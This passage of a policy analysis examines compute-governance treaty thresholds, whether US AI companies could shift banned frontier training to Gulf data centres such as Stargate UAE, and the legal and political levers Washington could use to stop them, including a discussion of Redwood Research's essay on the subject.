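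The draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the strictest detailed proposal. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level in the Sanders–Casar bill, and require monitoring of smaller runs above a lower threshold. Members would have to register and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, the equivalent of two ordinary AI servers. A country such as the UAE that joined would therefore have to declare practically all of its AI data centres, let inspectors check how customers used them, and pass a law banning runs above the limit.

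Most of the business could continue, because members could keep running existing models. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could still serve users in India and Europe. The UAE's national AI programme would suffer more. Training K2 Horizon's biggest model took about 2.45 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the limit, so the university in Abu Dhabi could not lawfully train another like it. Emirati officials who regard their own models as a matter of sovereignty might resent this more than the loss of foreign tenants.

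In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) set out a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping all training above a chosen level. Several of them were independent researchers, and one works for the campaign group PauseAI. Their eleven mechanisms, most of them taken from earlier MIRI research, fall into three groups. Technical measures would build limits into the chips, such as a cap on the number of operations or a licence the owner must renew. Tracing measures would follow each chip from the factory to its user. Regulation would restrict exports and set production quotas.

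Under the plan, a country that only houses chips would mainly work on tracing them. It would keep its part of a global chip register, make operators identify their customers, let auditors read the usage logs, and seize unregistered chips. It would have no duties at the production stage because it has no chip factories. The plan also separates setting the rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. This separation matters for the Gulf because the same small circle of officials in Abu Dhabi oversees the national AI company, its investors and the security services, so other members would hardly trust an audit run only by the UAE.

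The choice of threshold would decide which sites fall under the rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two figures from existing proposals: 10^25 operations for a training run, and a top speed of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. At 2.5 × 10^15 per chip, the second figure corresponds to 40,000 GB300s:

10^20 ÷ (2.5 × 10^15) = 40,000

The first phase of Stargate UAE, with room for at least 65,000 chips, would be well above that threshold. G42's original allowance of 35,000 chips would fall just below it, so a treaty that relied on size alone would not cover such a cluster, even though the cluster could perform 10^25 operations in about four days.

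### Whether one holdout is enough

Critics of any treaty can argue that every possible host would have to join, because one that stayed out could undo the agreement. Developers, investors and open models could all move there. As members stopped training, the holdout would face less competition, so a successful training run would be worth more. If that run produced a system nobody could control, the members would suffer too, even if they had kept to their own limits.

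Supporters answer that a holdout without chip factories depends on the countries that have them. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, the memory comes mainly from South Korea, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the governments concerned refused to supply non-members, a holdout could not build a new cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues base much of their plan on these few points in the supply chain. Several of the same governments already work together through Pax Silica to deny technology to China, and they could in principle do the same to a country that refused to join.

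Cutting off a country's chip supply works well if it has few chips when the treaty begins, but a country whose data centres are full could keep training for years. Caps built into the chips would solve that problem, but Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, especially hardware changes, are not ready for use.

Better training methods, at least published ones, would also help the holdout, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly lower the threshold, but the lower threshold would bind only members.

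The supply argument holds only if China also joins the treaty. China could otherwise send some of Huawei's scarce chips to a holdout that it wanted as a partner. If the United States and China both joined, Gulf states that refused would have nowhere to buy chips and would lose their most important foreign relationships. This is one reason MIRI's draft starts with those two countries.

An agreement that left out a major AI power would strengthen the Gulf governments' position, since both that power and the agreement's members would want their data centres and money. The Gulf governments would probably ask for something in return for joining, such as a guaranteed supply of chips for permitted uses. They would ask for more as the number of installed chips grew, so bringing Abu Dhabi in would take fewer concessions before Stargate UAE reaches its full gigawatt than after.

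## Whether a US company could move banned training to the Gulf

The Gulf's own developers are too far behind to attempt a frontier run, so the Gulf could become a serious haven only if an American company brought its models and methods. If Congress banned a kind of training, a company could do the banned work in a Gulf data centre it already uses and otherwise stay American. Moving the work there would take days but leave the company exposed to American law. The company could also try to leave the United States altogether, taking its headquarters, staff and models, but that would probably take years, and the government could block much of the move.

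### Using a data centre the company already has

Suppose OpenAI has a working cluster at Stargate UAE when the ban takes effect. Very little would have to cross the border to move the training there. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes, which would take under half an hour to send at 10 gigabits per second. The code is much smaller. Twenty trillion tokens of training text, about 80 terabytes, would take most of a day. The chips would already be in Abu Dhabi, the engineers could stay in San Francisco, and the company could pay its rent by bank transfer.

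None of this normally needs an export licence today, because BIS has removed its control on model weights and OpenAI is on the approved list for chips in the UAE. But the company's directors, its bank accounts, and most of its staff and computers are in the United States. If the ban covers work done abroad, prosecutors could charge the people responsible and ask a court to stop the run within days. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company could also be forced to dissolve.

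A US company's lawyers might suggest giving the training run to an Emirati subsidiary, since many American sanctions do not directly bind foreign subsidiaries. Congress closed that gap for Iran in 2012 by making American parent companies liable for their foreign subsidiaries' dealings with the country, and a training ban could use similar wording.

If Congress left foreign work out of the ban, the president could still try to stop it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This 1977 law lets a president block transactions with foreigners after declaring an emergency, so one order could forbid the company to pay its Emirati landlord. Since January 2025, the Treasury has used IEEPA to bar Americans from many investments in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the Sanders–Casar pause. The rule does not cover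 the UAE or renting computers, but it is a precedent for a wider rule.

A president who disliked the ban might not enforce it. The company would then have little reason to go to Abu Dhabi, because it could probably break the ban in Texas too. Breaking it would still be risky, since federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges and the next president might want them to. The move would be most attractive if the ban clearly applied only inside the United States, making the run in Abu Dhabi lawful, and the president was content to leave it that way.

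### Moving the whole company

A company that wanted to escape American law more completely would set up a parent company in Abu Dhabi to take over the American one. US tax rules discourage this. If the old shareholders still own at least 80% of the new parent, the United States generally taxes it as an American company, unless about a quarter of its staff, assets and income are in the new country. Moving valuable technology to the new parent can also bring a large tax bill. If Gulf investors took control instead, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, could review the takeover, and the president could block it.

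The staff would be harder to move than the company's registration. American citizens in Abu Dhabi would still owe US taxes and have to obey any US law that expressly covered Americans abroad. In October 2022, BIS barred Americans from helping certain advanced chip factories in China without a licence, and some American engineers there stopped work within days. The United States has no extradition treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar, so people who stayed in those countries would be fairly safe from arrest if the host government chose to protect them. They would risk arrest whenever they travelled elsewhere, and few researchers would accept that for a job they could replace.

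The company would also have to leave its American chips behind, since shipping them out is an export. It might then struggle to get new ones, because the foreign technology companies on the UAE's approved list are identified as American firms, and BIS could remove one that left the United States. It would also lose the exception for US-headquartered companies in Malaysia and four other countries (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026). Meanwhile, BIS is pressing G42 to become a US company by April 2027.

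The times in this table are rough estimates, and they assume that nobody stops the move.

| What has to cross the border | Using an existing Gulf data centre | Moving the whole company | How Washington could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Hours | Hours | A new BIS control; perhaps an IEEPA order |
| People | None, or a few engineers | Hundreds or thousands; about a year | The ban itself, if it covers Americans abroad |
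| Money and ownership | Rent; days | Accounts, shares and contracts; 6 to 12 months | An IEEPA order, tax law, review of foreign takeovers |
| Chips | None, if the cluster is large enough | New clusters in the Gulf; one to three years | Export licences and the approved list |

Building the new clusters would take longest. Khazna needed about 19 months to put up the buildings for 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, and a company leaving the United States would want many times that capacity. Since the Sanders–Casar pause would start immediately, a company would have to begin moving long before Congress voted on it.

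### Redwood Research's argument

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay published in early 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the most detailed case against the second kind of move. It covers companies that want to leave for any political reason, including strict rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

To escape the US government's influence, a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. An AI company based in Abu Dhabi that still rented computers from Amazon or Microsoft would not escape that influence, because the US government could order the cloud company to enforce its restrictions. Under a training ban, those American data centres would be useless for the banned work anyway.

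The essay's second premise is that the president could block the move without asking Congress. Export rules cover chips a company takes abroad for its own use as well as chips it sells. IEEPA would let the president freeze money or other property in which a foreigner has an interest. According to the essay, such property would probably include model weights. Anyone who broke these rules could go to prison.

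The point about chips is sound, but the essay is probably too confident about IEEPA. The law requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and that phrase does not easily fit an American company objecting to an American law, though Redwood Research notes that the government has read the condition broadly. IEEPA also exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that a file of weights is information too, and the courts do not seem to have settled that question.

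Redwood Research argues that nobody could make such a move in secret, because hundreds or thousands of people would have to know. Chip smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier company would need millions. The company's banks, shippers, cloud providers and advisers would face penalties for helping, so it would have to do most of the work alone.

A US company might decide to abandon its American property and start again abroad. According to the essay, individuals could probably leave with their own money, but the company would lose its lead unless it was already extremely far ahead. Most of the data centres it relied on would be in the United States. The US government could press foreign chip manufacturers, which need American tools, to refuse the company's orders. Major international banks would avoid the company to protect their American business, which would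 make it difficult even to pay salaries. The staff's knowledge would not make up for the lost weights and code.

The last premise is that Washington would want to stop the company. The essay compares such a move to Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, moving to Canada. It also notes that the government had threatened to cut Anthropic off from all defence contracts after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use its models. Republicans and Democrats have both treated leadership in AI as a matter of national security. The Trump White House called keeping that leadership a "national security imperative" in July 2025, and the Biden administration's diffusion rule would have made companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States.

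Redwood Research concludes from this that AI companies cannot credibly threaten to leave the US to avoid regulation. It also thinks a president could stop a company from leaving more easily than the government could nationalise it, because seizing private property would require Congress's consent.

### Objections and the author's replies

Readers discussing the essay online asked why a government that lets Nvidia sell chips to China, and lets companies build data centres in the Middle East, would suddenly become strict. The author accepted this as weak evidence that the administration was more permissive than the essay assumed, but argued that chip exports bring the United States profits, jobs and tax revenue, whereas a departing company would take some of those away. Officials can also defend exports as making other countries depend on American technology. And they can restrict chip sales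 later if AI becomes more important, but they cannot easily make a company come back.

These differences are convincing for a company that leaves the US for good, but less so for one that runs a banned project in Abu Dhabi while keeping its headquarters, jobs and taxes at home. A president who is lenient about exports might well be lenient about such a project too.

Another reader doubted that moving model weights would be illegal. That objection is stronger now that BIS has dropped its control on weights. To block a transfer, the government would have to make a new rule or rely on the uncertain emergency power, and it would have to act before the company sent the weights.

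A reader also brought up Mistral, a French AI company that former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded and that buys American chips without the US government objecting. The author replied that American staff could probably join foreign companies, but could not bring the intellectual property, the money or enough chips with them. An obvious mass departure would also provoke more of a reaction than a few people leaving at a time. A Gulf laboratory could still take a slower route, hiring researchers one at a time and starting from a downloaded open model. It would probably need years to catch up, because the researchers would leave their employers' secrets behind.

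One commenter thought the existing chips would hardly matter after about two years, because companies would by then be training on newer ones. This is a fair criticism of any argument based on where the data centres are today. Redwood Research answers that the US would still have influence over chip manufacturers for as long as the manufacturers needed American tools.

Others doubted that the company could find a suitable host, because a country outside the spheres of influence of the United States, China and the European Union would be too poor or too weak to protect it. The author thought that many countries might be suitable if the company could get financing, and named Saudi Arabia as a possible example. The need for financing does limit the choice. One reader cited figures from the data company Crunchbase that put venture capital investment in 2025 at $340 billion in the United States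 and $58 billion in Europe. Gulf governments have state funds large enough to replace some American investors, which few other possible hosts have. But they would still need American permission for the chips and American help with defence.

### The argument after a year of Gulf construction

Redwood Research assumes that nearly all the computing power of the large American cloud companies is in the United States, though it says it did not find good estimates for every frontier company. The assumption still held in December 2026, when Stargate UAE had finished buildings for 200 MW, about a sixth of the capacity of the computing equipment at Colossus 2 alone.

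The difference could be smaller by the end of 2028. Stargate UAE is due to have the equivalent of about two million H100s. The 200,000 chips approved for American-run centres in Qatar would add about half a million if they are comparable to the GB300. Together they would have roughly half the computing power planned for OpenAI's site in New Mexico. A company that could use only its Gulf clusters would fall behind rivals that kept their American ones, but a US ban would hold those rivals back as well. This seriously weakens the argument, because Redwood Research measures what a company would lose by leaving partly by its position against competitors still in the United States.

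The new clusters also change which US powers could stop a banned training run. If BIS has already let a company install hundreds of thousands of chips in Abu Dhabi and Doha, the company no longer has to smuggle millions out of Texas. Export controls would still limit its future chip purchases, but to stop a run on the chips already there, the government would have to act against the company, its staff or its payments.

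The essay's point about scale hardly matters for a run just above the Sanders–Casar threshold, which the first phase of Stargate UAE could finish in a couple of days once its chips are working. Redwood Research makes a good case that a frontier company could not leave the US and remain a frontier company. That does not rule out an American company carrying out one banned run abroad, and the essay does not claim that it does.

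### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

The clearest recent sign of the administration's attitude is a remark Donald Trump made at a press conference on 20 November 2026. He said the government would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries, then immediately added, "If they do that, they can." But they would have to pay "a tremendous tax" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He said China would otherwise "take all of them". He called the plan a breaking story and said he had not yet told his officials.

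He gave no rate, starting date or list of companies, and did not say whether the tax would apply to existing data centres. It is also unclear how he could impose it, because only Congress can impose federal taxes, as Bragg (2026) pointed out in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*. Emergency powers are not an obvious way to impose one, since the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA did not allow Trump to impose tariffs. Redwood Research thinks that this ruling does not weaken the president's power to block a company's departure, because tariffs are taxes and a block is an outright restriction. If that is right, a president could more easily forbid some transactions with a foreign data centre than tax them.

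The threat does not seem to have led to any policy by early December. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) reports that none of the White House's releases that day set one out. Three days later, on Monday, the Commerce Department announced the agreement to supply chips to Qatar. Two thirds of the chips are for data centres that American companies will operate there, the same kind of project the administration had threatened to punish companies for building.

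Money may partly explain the contradiction. The U.S. Department of Commerce linked the Qatar agreement to a broader economic partnership, which it valued at $1.2 trillion or more and which includes direct investment in the United States, and said the chip sales would be worth tens of billions of dollars. The administration may therefore accept American data centres in a country that offers enough in return, even if it dislikes a company spending its own money in Europe. Alternatively, Trump may have spoken before anyone had checked the plan against the negotiations with Qatar.

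Gulf business publications took the threat seriously. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) called it a new policy risk for $153 billion of planned data centres in the region. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, thought the uncertainty could give the region's own technology companies an advantage. A tax on American builders might not fall on G42, OpenAI's landlord at Stargate UAE.

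If the tax worked that way, it could make a haven slightly more likely. American companies would build less abroad and rent more from Gulf owners, so more of the chips would belong to companies that Congress cannot easily control. For a government worried about banned training, a law against doing such training abroad would be more useful than a tax on construction.

A company that announced a move to Abu Dhabi could not count on the president's support just because he shares its dislike of regulation. He opposes a ban on superintelligence, but he also wants the data centres at home. Stan reported that he would let the United States join a new AI programme with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis", because "we're keeping it in this country".

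### What local construction bans have done

American companies already face bans on building data centres in parts of the United States. New York adopted one in July 2026. Trump attacked it and blamed it on Governor Kathy Hochul's political motives, according to Combs (2026) in *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*. Some counties also have moratoria, and several states have considered statewide ones. In May, Lichtenberg (2026) described local opposition as an obstacle to billions of dollars' worth of projects in *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*. Bragg reported that voters in 13 states decided 53 ballot measures on data centres through November 2026 and favoured limiting development in 52 of them.

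It is too early to measure how these bans have affected where companies build. New York's was about five months old in December, and many of the ballot measures were newer. A developer turned away in one county can apply in the next county or in another state. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 4,000 data centres operating and almost 3,000 more planned or under construction, so a local ban leaves plenty of other places to build.

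Companies visibly offered more to the places that might still accept them. They promised to take fewer subsidies, keep fewer secrets and pay communities more, according to Newsday's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). Trump encouraged residents to bargain and gave examples of payments, including $50,000 for teachers in Louisiana. The Senate passed a bill on 19 November to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. All of this is meant to get data centres built in the United States.

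No project appears to have gone abroad because of a local ban. The closest case is Google's investment in Finland, though the evidence comes mainly from Trump. In September he wrote on social media that Google wanted to build there because getting permits in the United States seemed too difficult, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (*Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии*, 2026). He wanted the company to change its mind.

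Google (2026) had given a different account a few days earlier. It said that its plan to spend at least €13 billion on digital infrastructure in Finland in 2027 and 2028 extended more than 15 years of work there. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said he was not very worried about Trump's comments (Suopanki, 2026, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*).

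Finland turned out to have permit problems too. In October a Finnish regulator told Google to stop work because it had cleared an estimated 250,000 trees before the environmental review was finished (Hong, 2026, *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers*). Trump again used a Finnish project as his example when he threatened the tax in November.

Even if permits had driven Google to Finland, this would show only that a company can move a data centre. New York's ban does not apply in Finland, but Congress could write a training ban that applies to US companies even when they train in Finland or Abu Dhabi. Moving abroad would not by itself free a company from such a ban.

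Companies also build abroad to be close to customers, to have backup sites, and to comply with some countries' requirements that their citizens' data stay in the country. The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026) mentions payment processing as a service that works less well when servers are far away. Growth in the number of American data centres overseas is therefore weak evidence that companies are trying to avoid regulation.

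### Which work belongs overseas

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) considers, from the US government's perspective, which computing work can go to which countries and on what conditions. It does not ask whether the United States should allow advanced AI data centres abroad at all, because companies are already building them. The paper sets out a research plan for the following nine months and does not yet make recommendations. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, helps fund the project, and Google has a direct interest in the answer.

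Brookings expects problems with power, permits and local opposition to limit data centre construction in the United States. It does not conclude that training must move abroad, since the country still connects new data centres to power faster than most others.

The paper is concerned with four dangers:

- Spies or insiders could steal model weights, or secretly alter a system, at a site that holds much of a developer's most valuable work.
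- The host's laws could force a company to hand over data or change how it operates, even in a friendly country.
- The United States could come to depend on sites that it could not quickly replace, giving the host influence over American decisions.
- An enemy could attack the buildings, as Iran did in March 2026, and no agreement with the host can guarantee their safety.

Dependence on Gulf data centers matters most for a ban that has not yet passed. If OpenAI did much of its training in Abu Dhabi when Congress began debating a pause, the UAE could threaten to restrict the company's access unless Congress exempted work done there. American officials might accept, especially if the alternative was writing off tens of billions of dollars of equipment. Brookings cautiously compares this danger to the concentration of chip manufacturing in Taiwan, an island the United States now has a strong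 interest in defending. Deciding what training may happen in the Gulf would be easier before companies build the largest clusters there.

The paper's concern about host law also applies to a company that wants to leave the United States. At home, the company can challenge a government order in independent courts and lobby Congress to change the law. In Abu Dhabi, it would probably rent from G42, which a senior official controls. If the Abu Dhabi government demanded a copy of the model's weights, a company that had already fallen out with the US government would have little protection.
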